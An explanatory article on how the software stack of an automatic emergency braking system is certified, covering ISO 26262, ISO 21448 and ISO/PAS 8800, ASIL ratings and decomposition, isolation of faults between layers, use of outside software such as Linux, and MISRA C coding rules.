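# Certifying the full software stack of a safety-critical AI system: coding standards, documentation and engineering culture as evidence

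## What it means to certify a software stack for active safety

Active safety systems are vehicle functions that act before a collision to prevent it or make it less severe, whereas passive safety equipment, such as seat belts and airbags, protects people once the collision has begun. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), for example, monitors the road ahead, alerts the driver to a likely frontal collision and applies the brakes if the driver reacts too late or not at all. Nearly all new vehicles in the United States now have AEB. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell there.

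An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system depends on software throughout, and a fault in that software can hurt people in two ways. The car may fail to brake for someone in the road, or it may brake hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. Certification is meant to give people outside the development team a reason to believe that both failures are acceptably unlikely. The word usually suggests that somebody independent has checked the product and found it safe, but in the car industry it often means something narrower and sometimes involves no independent check at all.

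### The layers of an emergency-braking stack

The software stack is all the software between the sensor and the actuator, which here means between the camera and the brakes. Take an ordinary family car with a forward camera and a radar. Its AEB stack has six layers:

- Sensor drivers read raw data from the camera and radar, put a time stamp on each frame and raise an error when a sensor goes silent.
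- The operating system divides processor time among the programs and keeps each program out of the others' memory.
- Middleware carries messages between programs, for instance from the camera driver to the object detector.
- The object detector is a neural network. Engineers did not write its rules by hand but trained it on labelled images. For each object it outputs a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score.
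- The braking decision weighs distance against closing speed and selects a warning, braking or no action.
- The brake command turns that choice into a request for deceleration and sends it over the vehicle's network to the brake controller.

These layers share little spare time. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second and, braking at 9 m/s², stops in about 10.7 metres (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car has 9.3 metres, or two thirds of a second, to detect them and apply the brakes. It can lose that time if a camera driver passes on an old frame, the operating system runs the detector late, or the detector needs several more frames to recognise a figure in dark clothing. These faults can lead to the same collision but fall under different standards.

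### Three standards for three kinds of cause

ISO 26262 is the industry's standard for functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics and software. Its sixth part covers software, from safety requirements through architecture, coding and unit verification to tests of the finished embedded program. How strictly engineers must do this work depends on a rating called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The scope statement for that part (ISO, 2018) limits the standard to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, including interactions between systems, and excludes "nominal performance". The standard therefore covers an operating system that runs the detector late, but not a detector that meets its specification and still recognises pedestrians too late, because it sets no figure for how well an AEB system must brake. *Assessment of Safety Standards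 for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a review for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a related weakness in the first edition, which defined malfunctions relative to the manufacturer's own design intent and so could miss accidents in which every component works as intended but the combination is dangerous. The review also notes that the standard relies on the phrase "unreasonable risk" without defining it further.

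ISO 21448 covers much of what ISO 26262 leaves out. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as its designers intended. ISO (2022) distinguishes two sources of such risk. The specification may be insufficient, for example because nobody considered a person pushing a bicycle across the road, or the performance may be insufficient, for example because the camera cannot detect dark clothing at dusk. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which could plausibly include a driver relying on AEB for routine braking. It names emergency intervention systems, which include AEB, among its main applications. It excludes cybersecurity threats, deliberate abuse and faults that ISO 26262 covers, and it is not meant for older functions with well-trusted verification methods, such as stability control.

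The newest of the three documents, ISO/PAS 8800, applies to vehicle systems that contain artificial intelligence, especially machine learning. PAS stands for publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full international standard. According to ISO (2024), the document addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements. In the example stack, the AI element is the object detector. A detector that misses people in dark clothing is also a SOTIF problem, so the two documents overlap. ISO/PAS 8800 adds safety work on the trained model itself and on how it is developed, though it does not cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

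ISO has marked all three documents for revision, but they are at very different stages. ISO 26262 is the furthest along. On 14 October 2026 ISO (2026) opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management and confidence in software tools, so voting should run into early January 2027. DIN, the German standards body, also lists Part 2, on safety management, as a draft international standard (*ISO/DIS 26262-2*). The British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA expected the whole third edition in the last quarter of 2027, subject to change (*Evolution of Functional Safety*, 2024). A second edition of ISO 21448 is much further off, as ISO (2026) began the study of a working draft only on 3 July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 is to grow into a series of full standards. In October 2026 ISO (2026) registered a first part on definitions and concepts and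 a second on general requirements, which leaves specific methods such as machine learning to later parts. For now, certificates refer to the 2018 text of ISO 26262, the 2022 text of ISO 21448 or the 2024 text of ISO/PAS 8800, and it is worth checking which year a certificate names.

### Four things that go by the name of certification

A process certificate covers how an organisation works. A commercial testing and inspection company usually issues it after an audit. Several of these companies, including TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV Nord, share the TÜV name but are separate firms. ISO 26262 does not require an outside certificate, though a carmaker may demand one from its suppliers. A typical example is the certificate that the auditor IQC gave Mobileye, the Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, for its quality management system under the general standard ISO 9001. Its scope includes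 "development of vision technology". It expires in April 2027 and is valid until then only if the system continues to operate satisfactorily. Such a certificate commits the organisation to keep working the way the auditor saw, but does not certify any particular car or release of code.

The same kinds of company also issue product or component certificates, after examining a specific piece of hardware or software and its documents. A recent example involves an operating system, although the issuer called its result an "assessment". *Elektrobit and Mobileye Collaborate on Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* (Shiraguppi, 2026) reported that TÜV Nord had given a positive technical assessment to a version of Linux from the software supplier Elektrobit, for use up to ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four ASIL ratings. Such a result applies to the version that the assessor examined and the conditions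 of use that the supplier stated. It means that the operating system is a suitable base for some safety functions, but it does not cover the braking logic that runs on top of it or whether the carmaker's engineers have configured the system as its supplier assumed.

In the European Union, and in many countries outside it, a manufacturer may not sell a new model until a national government authority has granted it type approval. The authority relies on a designated test organisation, often one of the TÜV companies, to run the prescribed tests and inspect the documents. UN Regulation No. 152 sets the tests for AEB on cars and vans. After approval, the manufacturer must build every car to match the approved type and return to the authority when a change affects anything the authority approved.

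The same firms work for authorities and for private clients, so announcements can leave it unclear which kind of work they describe. In March 2026, after an audit against Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the European rules for approving fully automated vehicles, TÜV SÜD issued what S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* describes as a formal recommendation. Mobileye's own account uses "certifies" in its title, but its text describes a recommendation and a step toward meeting the standards for wider deployment. Such a recommendation may well help a later application for approval, but it does not permit anyone to sell a car.

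The United States has no type approval for cars, so manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no official approves a car before it goes on sale. Van Eikema Hommes explains that federal law requires manufacturers to declare that their vehicles conform to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA must write those standards in objective terms, so that the manufacturer and the agency can run the same test and get the same result. One example is FMVSS 127, the AEB rule that NHTSA adopted in 2024. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Mobileye Ready to Meet FMVSS 127 with Vision-Only System*, a car must avoid contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians at any time of day. It must also apply the brakes when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. If NHTSA later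 tests the car and finds that it fails, the manufacturer is answerable for its declaration.

Neither FMVSS 127 compliance nor ISO 26262 certification guarantees the other. A car might pass every FMVSS 127 test while its code contains a timing fault that appears once in ten million hours, and a supplier might hold an ISO 26262 certificate for a stack that brakes weakly, provided the braking meets its specification.

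### Two certificates from 2026

On 22 October 2026 Mobileye received what it presented as TÜV SÜD's first certificate of its kind for automatic emergency braking (AEB). The company's release, PR Newswire's *Mobileye获得TÜV南德首张AEB检验证书* (2026), states that an independent audit found the AEB development process to conform to ISO 21448. The release's Chinese term for the certificate can mean either an inspection or a testing certificate. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026), a fuller account in English, has "testing" in its headline but describes no test of a braking car. The auditors examined the development process and how Mobileye identifies, assesses and reduces risks, including those from the limits of sensors and perception. Mobileye's chief safety officer, Almog Shany, spoke of reproducible processes, systematic risk assessment and clearly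 defined responsibilities.

For the example stack, a process that conforms to ISO 21448 should lead engineers to look for low sun, dark clothing and a bicycle at an odd angle, and to do so the same way on every project. This is useful because a camera-based system is likely to struggle in these conditions. But ISO 21448 excludes the faults that belong to ISO 26262, so the certificate doesn't cover an operating system that runs the detector late. Gasgoo also gives no software release, vehicle model or measured braking result to which the certificate would apply. It reports that Mobileye uses the same safety procedures in its wider work on driver assistance and autonomous vehicles, which may be true, but the audit was of the AEB process.

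TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced the other certificate, its first under ISO/PAS 8800, on 27 August 2026. It went to the product development and research centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese state-owned carmaker. The headline refers to certifying the "safe development of AI-based vehicle systems", but according to the text, the certification covers the centre's management processes. It does not cover a detector, a dataset or a vehicle. TÜV Rheinland lists product certification as a separate service, and says only that evidence structured in this way "may also be relevant" to type approval and product liability.

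In the same announcement, the company points out that for AI systems "assessing the software alone is not sufficient", because datasets, models, training and behaviour in operation can all matter to safety. If so, a certificate for management processes shows that Dongfeng's centre has a procedure for examining those things, but not what its engineers will find when they apply it to each pedestrian detector they train.

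Neither company necessarily misled anyone, since both announcements state the scope below the headline. But a car buyer who hears that the emergency braking is "TÜV-certified" will probably picture a car stopping in front of a test dummy, which the auditors did not certify in either case.

### Why the way of working counts as evidence

Testing whether a car brakes properly is the right way to check ordinary performance, and FMVSS 127 takes this approach. Rare faults are harder to catch by testing, which is the reason to certify the development process as well.

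Suppose a software stack brakes for no reason at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The probability of seeing no such event in t hours of driving is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need enough trouble-free hours to bring that probability down to 0.05, which is about 3/λ hours. If the target, for illustration, is one false emergency stop in 100 million hours, the test needs 300 million hours without one. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years. The roads and weather would have to match those that customers meet, and the software would have to stay the same throughout, because a changed program is strictly a new one with no test hours.

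Missed braking is even harder to measure, because misses must be counted per emergency and most hours of driving contain no emergencies. By the same reasoning, showing that the system misses fewer than one emergency in 10,000 takes about 30,000 realistic emergencies in a row without a miss. Simulation can easily generate that many, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation is realistic. Mathematical proof can rule out certain faults in a piece of code for every possible input, but it cannot easily establish that a neural network will recognise every pedestrian, because nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

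Engineers also cannot always learn from accidents. Van Eikema Hommes cites a National Academy of Sciences study which found that software errors and intermittent electronic faults may leave no physical trace. Because trustworthy failure rates for software are lacking, aviation's software standard, DO-178C, grades the required work by how severe the consequences of a failure would be, without considering its probability. Van Eikema Hommes suggested that the car industry could do the same.

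So the standards rely partly on evidence of how people made the software. Process evidence documents the work and includes safety plans, minutes of design reviews, training records, proof that a second engineer checked each change, and an auditor's report. Product evidence consists of findings about the software itself, such as test results for this release, the longest time the braking decision took to run, or the detector's miss rate on a set of night-time images. ISO divides the requirements of ISO 26262 in a similar way. Some are technical and concern building functional safety into the product, while others concern the development process and serve to demonstrate "the capability of an organization".

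Process evidence can bear on faults that product tests have not triggered. Reviewers who look at every line of code that affects the brake command have some chance of catching a fault that would appear once in ten million hours. But this evidence depends on a general belief that teams who work this way leave fewer dangerous faults behind, and a particular team may be an exception. It is also hard to say how much conformity is enough. Process standards, as Van Eikema Hommes observes, have no objective pass mark comparable to that of a braking test, and the level of safety they deliver can vary with how developers apply them. HORIBA MIRA, looking back on nearly 20 years of industry work with ISO 26262, still found "tick box" mentalities, although the standard specifies what to do and not necessarily how. A team can hold every planned review and produce the minutes without anyone having read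 the code closely.

Coding standards do not fit neatly into either kind of evidence. Van Eikema Hommes puts MISRA C, a set of rules for safer use of the C programming language, in a separate category with the software architecture standard AUTOSAR. Both prescribe features of the design, whereas ISO 26262 prescribes a process and the federal standards prescribe performance. She considers such rules powerful for preventing hazards but too narrow to establish the safety of a whole system. A clean MISRA C report on the braking code is direct product evidence that the code avoids certain risky constructions. It is only indirect evidence that the car will brake in time for the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, and it covers only the layers that engineers wrote by hand in C.

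## Dividing the stack into layers and setting the rigour each one needs

Under ISO 26262, the rigour required of each layer of an emergency-braking stack depends on what a fault in that layer could do to people. Before writing any code, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which they assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) to each dangerous behaviour of the car. They then apply that rating to every layer that could cause the behaviour, including layers they bought or downloaded.

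### Rating unintended full braking

The analysis begins by drawing a boundary around the function under study, which ISO 26262 calls the item. Here the item is the AEB function, from camera and radar to the request for deceleration, and the brake controller is outside it. The boundary determines who has to deal with which fault. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a report for NHTSA, leaves out faults in other systems that might send the brakes a wrong request. A brake controller that carries out a false request is working as designed, so the AEB team has to prevent the false request.

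Next the engineers list the ways the function could go wrong and the situations in which that could happen. Becker and colleagues drew up 201 situations from six variables, including speed, road surface and traffic. One situation is enough for the example stack. The car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway, with another car behind it, when the software requests full braking although the road ahead is clear. The engineers rate this event on three scales.

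Severity is the extent of the harm, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). A collision from behind at motorway speed can kill, so the rating is S3.

Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, regardless of how often the fault occurs. The scale runs from E0 to E4, and Becker and colleagues assign E4 to situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time. For many owners, motorway driving with another vehicle behind easily exceeds that threshold.

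Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time, rated from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). These people include other road users, and here the outcome depends mainly on the driver behind. If both cars brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap at least as long as his reaction time. For a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 50 metres at 120 km/h. Suppose the team judges that most drivers keep enough distance and chooses C2, "normally controllable".

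A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an ASIL. For the highest severity, S3, it reads as follows, where QM (quality management) means that ordinary good development practice is enough:

| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

S3, E4 and C2 give ASIL C. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a shortcut for finding the level by adding the three numbers. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C, and 10, the maximum, means D.

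The controllability rating is the weak point, because a team that trusted following drivers less would choose C3 and arrive at ASIL D. Becker and colleagues gave ASIL D to unintended deceleration in their brake system. Their analysts could not agree on another hazard, unintended propulsion, where one rated a high-speed situation C2 and another rated it C3. An ASIL is a recorded judgement, and an assessor who wants to test this one should ask what evidence the team has about following distances.

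A team can also lower the rating by changing the function. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, and compares it with ordinary driver assistance. In a lane-keeping system, a simple limiter on the steering force can meet the ASIL D requirements by itself. The driver can probably correct anything the rest of the software does within that limit, so the rest often needs only QM.

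A limiter can restrict AEB less, because AEB is meant to brake hard. At up to 100 km/h, a car whose limiter cut braking short would fail the no-contact test in FMVSS 127. Above that speed the rule requires only that the brakes come on, so the team could cap how long or how hard the car brakes on a motorway. If nearly every following driver could avoid harm under that cap (C1), a false intervention within it would rate ASIL B, and only the limiter would need ASIL C.

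### Rating a failure to brake

If the software fails to brake for a stationary car, the driver is in the same position as someone without AEB and should be watching the road anyway. Sini and Violante (2020), in *A simulation-based methodology for aiding advanced driver assistance systems hazard analysis*, examined this hazard in a vehicle simulator. They disabled the AEB without warning in twelve scenarios taken from the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, NHTSA and European regulations. They derived severity from the speed difference at impact, with S3 starting at 36 km/h, and controllability from the time left before collision, with C3 below three seconds and C1 from four seconds. They rated exposure E4 throughout, so they did not need the statistics that a lower rating would have required. Seven scenarios were rated ASIL B, one ASIL A and one ASIL D, and three needed no ASIL.

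The ASIL D rating came from a scenario in which two cars were travelling at 50 km/h, 12 metres apart, and the leading car braked hard. The standard normally requires the worst rating for a hazard, but Sini and Violante attributed this case to misuse by a driver who deliberately follows too closely, and settled on ASIL B. If I were the assessor, I would want more argument before accepting that.

 A gap of 12 metres at 50 km/h lasts 0.86 seconds, and plenty of drivers follow that closely.

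Their scenarios also contained no pedestrians. When someone steps out 20 metres ahead of the example car, the driver has no time to react, so the event rates S3 and C3. The ASIL then depends on exposure. The table gives B if such moments are rare enough for E2, and C at E3. The example stack will use B, which assumes the team has accident statistics to support E2.

One function therefore has two ratings, because an ASIL belongs to a safety goal and not to the whole function, as Sini and Violante stress. The two goals also conflict. If engineers raise the level of certainty required before the software brakes, the car will make fewer false stops but miss more pedestrians. NHTSA included false-activation tests in its AEB rule alongside the tests in which the car must brake. But IHS Markit reported that the carmakers' US association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, criticised the agency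 for lacking comprehensive data to show that false braking is rare, and asked for an estimate of the extra rear-end collisions.

### From safety goals to software requirements

A safety goal is a requirement on the whole car, such as "no full braking without an obstacle" (ASIL C) or "brake when a collision is imminent" (ASIL B). *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes safety goals as the top-level requirements from which engineers derive all the others. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that each derived requirement inherits the ASIL of its goal. The ASIL determines which test techniques and documents the team must use.

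The ASIL C goal might lead to a chain of three requirements. The braking decision must not request full braking unless the radar also reports an obstacle. The brake command must discard any request more than 100 milliseconds old. The operating system must stop other programs from overwriting the measured distance. All three carry ASIL C, and a layer that serves both goals takes the higher of its ratings.

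*Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, recommends finding such requirements by going through the software architecture with guide words such as "too late", "too often" and "stuck-at". For the brake command, "stuck-at" describes a request that stays at full braking after the obstacle has gone. ZVEI advises against assigning probabilities to such failures because software does not wear out as hardware does. A software fault either violates a safety requirement or does not, and if it does, the team needs a measure against it.

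### Splitting a rating between independent elements

ASIL C is hard to meet for an object detector whose behaviour comes from training data. ISO 26262 allows teams to ease the requirement through ASIL decomposition. If two independent elements can each uphold the safety goal alone, the team may develop one or both to a lower rating than the goal's. An ASIL C requirement can become B plus A, or C plus QM. ASIL D can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. Engineers write the original rating in brackets, as in QM(C), because they must still integrate and test the combination at that level.

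In the example stack, the camera's detector requests braking, and a short, conventional program checks whether the radar detects something in the same place. The car brakes fully only if the radar check confirms the detection. For the goal of preventing false braking, the radar check can then be rated C(C) and the detector QM(C).

The same arrangement makes missed braking more likely, because both sensors must now detect an obstacle before the brakes engage. If each sensor independently misses one obstacle in 100, the pair misses almost two in 100. A third sensor and a two-out-of-three vote avoid this trade-off, because an error in one sensor can then neither trigger the brakes nor block them.

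Werling and colleagues use such a vote to show how much independence helps. In their example, three sensors face 1,000 pedestrian encounters and miss none, one and two respectively. Their estimated chances of failure are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. But if heavy spray blinded two sensors together in one encounter in 1,000, the vote would fail at least that often, about 90 times the estimated rate.

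Two software elements can also fail from a single cause. They may run on the same processor, share a clock or contain the same misreading of a requirement. Before a team may claim the lower ratings, it has to look for such common causes and remove them or control their effects.

### Keeping faults from spreading

Two programs on one computer are not independent if one can interfere with the other. ISO 26262 therefore requires freedom from interference wherever software with different safety ratings runs together, and ZVEI sorts interference into memory, timing and communication.

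Memory interference occurs when a program writes outside its own region of memory. A faulty camera driver, for example, could change the stored distance to the nearest obstacle from 80 metres to 2. A memory protection unit, a part of the processor that the operating system configures, blocks such writes. ZVEI considers this typically necessary for ASIL C and D. A simpler method is to store each critical value twice, the second time with every bit inverted, and compare the copies before use, but this only detects the damage.

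A program stuck in an endless loop can cause timing interference by leaving the braking decision no processor time. The usual defence is a watchdog, a timer that triggers a safe reaction unless the program reports on schedule. For ASIL C and D, engineers typically also check that the program's steps run in the right order and at the right times.

The sender adds a checksum and a running counter to each message so that the receiver can detect communication faults. A wrong checksum reveals corruption, and a repeated counter value reveals an old message. The receiver can also check whether a value is plausible. ZVEI's example of an implausible value is a speed of 0 km/h that arrives 20 milliseconds after a reading of 100 km/h.

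None of these mechanisms catches a well-formed message whose content is false. If the detector reports a pedestrian who is not there, the message still passes as long as it arrives on time with a correct checksum, so the stack also needs the radar check.

The ratings for the example stack could then look like this:

| Layer | Illustrative rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor drivers | B (camera), C (radar) | A silent camera can cause missed braking; the check on false braking relies on the radar |
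| Operating system | C | It enforces the separation between programs |
| Middleware | QM | Sender and receiver check every message themselves |
| Object detector | B | Its code can cause missed braking; the radar check guards against false braking |
| Braking decision | C | It contains the radar check |
| Brake command | C | No later layer of the stack can stop a false request |

The detector's B rating covers faults in its code, such as a memory error that erases a detection, but not how well the trained network recognises people.

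A team can avoid separating the software by developing all of it to the highest rating. ZVEI finds this sensible when most of the software is safety-related, because it removes the partitions and the processor time they use. It works poorly for outside software, because the team often does not know how it was developed and cannot influence its developers.

### Software that the team did not write

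Most stacks contain a great deal of outside software, and a team has four main ways to justify using it.

A company can buy a safety element out of context, which is a component developed to an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) without knowing which car it would go into. The supplier assumes certain safety requirements and conditions of use and lists them in a safety manual. According to ZVEI, the buyer must verify that the assumed requirements match those of the actual system and that every condition holds. If a requirement doesn't match or a condition doesn't hold, the buyer has to add safety measures or choose another component.

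The team can also qualify existing software, which is one of the supporting processes in Part 8 of ISO 26262. In outline, the team specifies what it needs from the component, tests it against that specification under normal and faulty conditions, and reviews its known errors. This works best for small, stable components.

Linux is large and changes often. In a presentation on qualifying it for ASIL B, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) put version 6.5 of the kernel, the core of the operating system, at 36.8 million lines of code, with about nine changes an hour. A product typically uses only 5 to 10 per cent of that code, but even 5 per cent is 1.8 million lines. At 1,500 lines per engineer per year, qualifying them by traditional methods would take 1,226 engineers a year and cost about $300 million. NVIDIA's figures are approximate, but this approach would be impractical even if they were far off.

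A third possibility is a proven-in-use argument, which relies on the component's record in service. As in the calculation for test driving, the chance of t hours without a failure at rate λ, e^(−λt), must fall to 1 − confidence, so

t = −ln(1 − confidence) / λ

The ASIL D limit is one incident per billion hours. Meeting it at 70 per cent confidence takes about 1.2 billion hours without a failure, since −ln(0.3) is 1.204. If each car runs for 400 hours a year, that is a million cars for three years. A limit ten times looser would take 120 million hours. Raising the confidence to 95 per cent at the ASIL D limit would take 3 billion.

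*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a European railway standard that recommends, for its two highest safety levels, one million operating hours and at least two years of experience with different equipment, along with safety analysis and records of even minor changes. A million hours without failure shows, at 70 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1.2 per million hours, a bound more than a thousand times weaker than the automotive ASIL D limit. Schäbe and Braband also insist that only a physical system running the software can fail, not the software itself, so the hours count only for comparable hardware and conditions.

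For AEB, a service record is weak evidence about missed braking, for the same reason as test driving, and it may also lack the necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that allows or overrides an automated car's planned movement. They show that a log that counts failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. If the monitor makes the car brake and nobody is hurt, the record also does not show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

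The remaining option is to leave the software as it is and isolate it behind a monitor developed to the required ASIL. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design in which one program proposes an action, a checker approves or rejects it, and a simple fallback takes over if the checker rejects it. For AEB, the fallback can be to switch the function off and warn the driver, who is still driving. Monitors can also be used with neural networks, though they are harder to design. NVIDIA cautions that this approach to Linux depends heavily on external monitoring and ties the operating system closely to its monitors.

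### An early attempt to measure a whole stack

*Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262* (Tabani, 2019) was an early test of how far existing software was from the standard. It applied the standard's software guidelines to Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and used quantitative and qualitative measures of compliance for design, implementation and testing. The study's starting point was that much driving software comes from the mainstream market and was not developed for cars or any other critical use.

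Timing was a particular problem. ISO 26262 expects tests of how much processor time and memory the software needs. *En-Route*, by Alcon, Tabani and colleagues, found that much of current practice fails on such frameworks because they are so complex, but it also showed ways to make the tests workable.

Most object detectors run on graphics processors (GPUs), which add another obstacle because a team cannot inspect library code that the manufacturer keeps closed. This problem has persisted since the Apollo study. The Spanish research centre Ikerlan (2026) still describes GPU software as closed-source and non-deterministic, with development workflows that are not fully aligned with ISO 26262.

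### Certified platforms today

A GPU manufacturer can address the GPU problem by having its own software assessed. NVIDIA's DriveOS, the system software for its in-car computers, includes the CUDA libraries for GPU computing and TensorRT, which runs trained networks. NVIDIA's *Safe Travels* reported that TÜV SÜD had assessed an earlier version against ISO 26262, and in December 2025 NVIDIA described DriveOS as TÜV-certified "up to ASIL D".

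The words "up to" mean that some functions may be certified to a lower level, so a buyer has to check the certificate and safety manual to find out which ones reach the highest. DriveOS is also part of a larger collection called Halos, which includes chips, tools, AI models and design principles, and the ASIL D certificate does not cover all of it. NVIDIA describes its chip and reference board as "safety assessed", with ASIL D for systematic faults but only a level above ASIL B for random hardware faults. It counts more than 30 certificates and assessment reports in all. A buyer should ask competing suppliers, such as QNX for operating systems and Apex.AI for middleware, the same questions about version, hardware and conditions of use.

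Linux has not reached the same level. The kernel is hard to certify mainly because any code running inside it can write to nearly all of the computer's memory, including that of safety-related programs. NVIDIA proposes to give each ASIL its own protected memory, so that code can write only to data of the same or a lower rating, and to add watchdogs for timing. TÜV SÜD judged this plan "generally suitable for ASIL B", though NVIDIA had not yet carried out the central safety analyses. Elektrobit's Linux has a positive assessment up to ASIL B, and Red Hat has chosen to certify its version continuously as the code changes.

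In the example stack, an ASIL B system could host the camera's detector. The radar check and the brake command need ASIL C, so they would have to run elsewhere, such as on a separate microcontroller with its own operating system.

### Why certified parts do not make a certified stack

Even if the team buys a certified component for every layer, each supplier makes assumptions about the surrounding layers, and two reasonable assumptions can contradict each other. The operating system's supplier may decide that the safe reaction to an internal fault is to stop sending messages. In an example from Becker and colleagues, a brake control algorithm that receives no new data may continue in its previous state. If the last message requested full braking, the car keeps braking, although both components did what their suppliers intended.

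Components can also each meet their time limits and still take too long together. The example car has 670 milliseconds to spare for the pedestrian 20 metres ahead. Suppose the operating system needs 200 milliseconds to notice and restart a stalled program, the middleware 150 to restore the connection, the detector 167 to confirm the pedestrian over five frames, and the brakes 200 to build up pressure. The total is 717 milliseconds, so the car is still moving at about 12 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

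Interactions like these account for a large share of the possible causes identified in a hazard analysis. Becker and colleagues identified 722 distinct factors that could lead to unsafe control of their brake system, of which 51 were software errors and 162 were hazardous interactions with other vehicle components. These are counts of possible causes, not accident frequencies, but a supplier who certifies one component in isolation can examine few of the 162 interactions.

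Component certificates spare the integrator's team from repeating the supplier's work inside each part, but the team still has to make the argument that the parts are safe together. For each component, it records how the car meets every assumption in the safety manual, with a test or analysis as evidence. It also measures the longest delay across the complete stack and injects faults to check whether one layer's safe reaction suits the next layer.

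## Adopting a coding standard and recording departures from it

Once each layer has a rating, the team chooses a programming language for it and decides how to use that language safely. Part 6 of ISO 26262 requires coding guidelines but does not prescribe a particular set. It lists the topics they should cover, including low complexity, a restricted subset of the language, strong typing, defensive programming, style and naming. The standard counts checking code against coding guidelines as static analysis. It gives static analysis its strongest recommendation at all four ASILs, as shown in a table reproduced by exida, a functional-safety consultancy.

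A company may write its own guidelines or adopt a published set. *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* (2020) cites a survey of embedded-software professionals in which MISRA C was the most widely used published set. A published set may leave some of the listed topics open. The AUTOSAR rules for C++ do not cover style guides, according to Automotive IQ's *Using AUTOSAR C++ coding guidelines to streamline ISO 26262 compliance*. MISRA C also leaves layout and naming to each company.

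### Why C needs restrictions

The C standard specifies the results of hundreds of constructs only partly or not at all. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) gives two reasons. This freedom lets compilers translate C operations directly into whatever instructions a processor has, which makes programs fast, and the ISO standard had to accommodate existing compilers that differed from one another. C also does no error checking at run time, again for speed. Three kinds of incompletely specified behaviour matter most for safety.

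The C standard places no requirement on what happens when a program's behaviour is undefined. For example, shifting the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 places is undefined. On Intel's PC processors since the 286, the result can be 1, because they use only the last five bits of the shift count and a shift by 32 becomes a shift by 0. The compiler may also produce something else. A programmer would probably expect 0, since the single 1 has dropped off the end.

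Behaviour is unspecified when the language standard permits several outcomes and the compiler's documentation need not state which one occurs. For example, each call in `next_distance() - next_distance()` might fetch the next radar reading. If the readings are 40 and 38 metres, the result is 2 or −2, depending on which call runs first.

Implementation-defined behaviour, such as the size of an ordinary integer, must be documented for each compiler but can differ between them. Sonar's *Rule 8.20.1* gives the example of adding the unsigned constants 10,000 and 60,000. The sum is 70,000 with 32-bit integers but 4,464 with 16-bit integers, which wrap around to zero after 65,535.

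Compilers often accept such code without a warning, and it may pass every test until the team changes its compiler or processor.

### How MISRA C is built

MISRA C began when Ford and Land Rover found that they were separately writing rules for using C in cars. The MISRA consortium published the first edition in 1998. MISRA's *Frequently asked questions* lists MISRA C:2025, published in March 2025, as the current edition. LDRA, which sells a checking tool, counts 79 changes to the guidelines in this edition, most of them editorial, with four new guidelines and two deletions. SciTools' *MISRA C 2025* lists 223 guidelines in all.

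Each guideline is either a rule or a directive. An engineer can judge compliance with a rule from the source code and the compiler's documented behaviour. Rule 17.2, for example, forbids functions that call themselves. Judging compliance with a directive also requires information from requirements, design documents or the team's working practices. Directive 4.1 requires that "run-time failures shall be minimized", and an engineer cannot judge compliance with it without knowing which values the program will receive on the road.

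Each guideline is also classed as mandatory, required or advisory. SciTools' list has 22 mandatory guidelines, which engineers may never break, and 154 required ones, which they may break only with a formal deviation. Engineers should follow the other 47, which are advisory, as far as is practical and note where they do not, but they need no formal deviation to depart from them.

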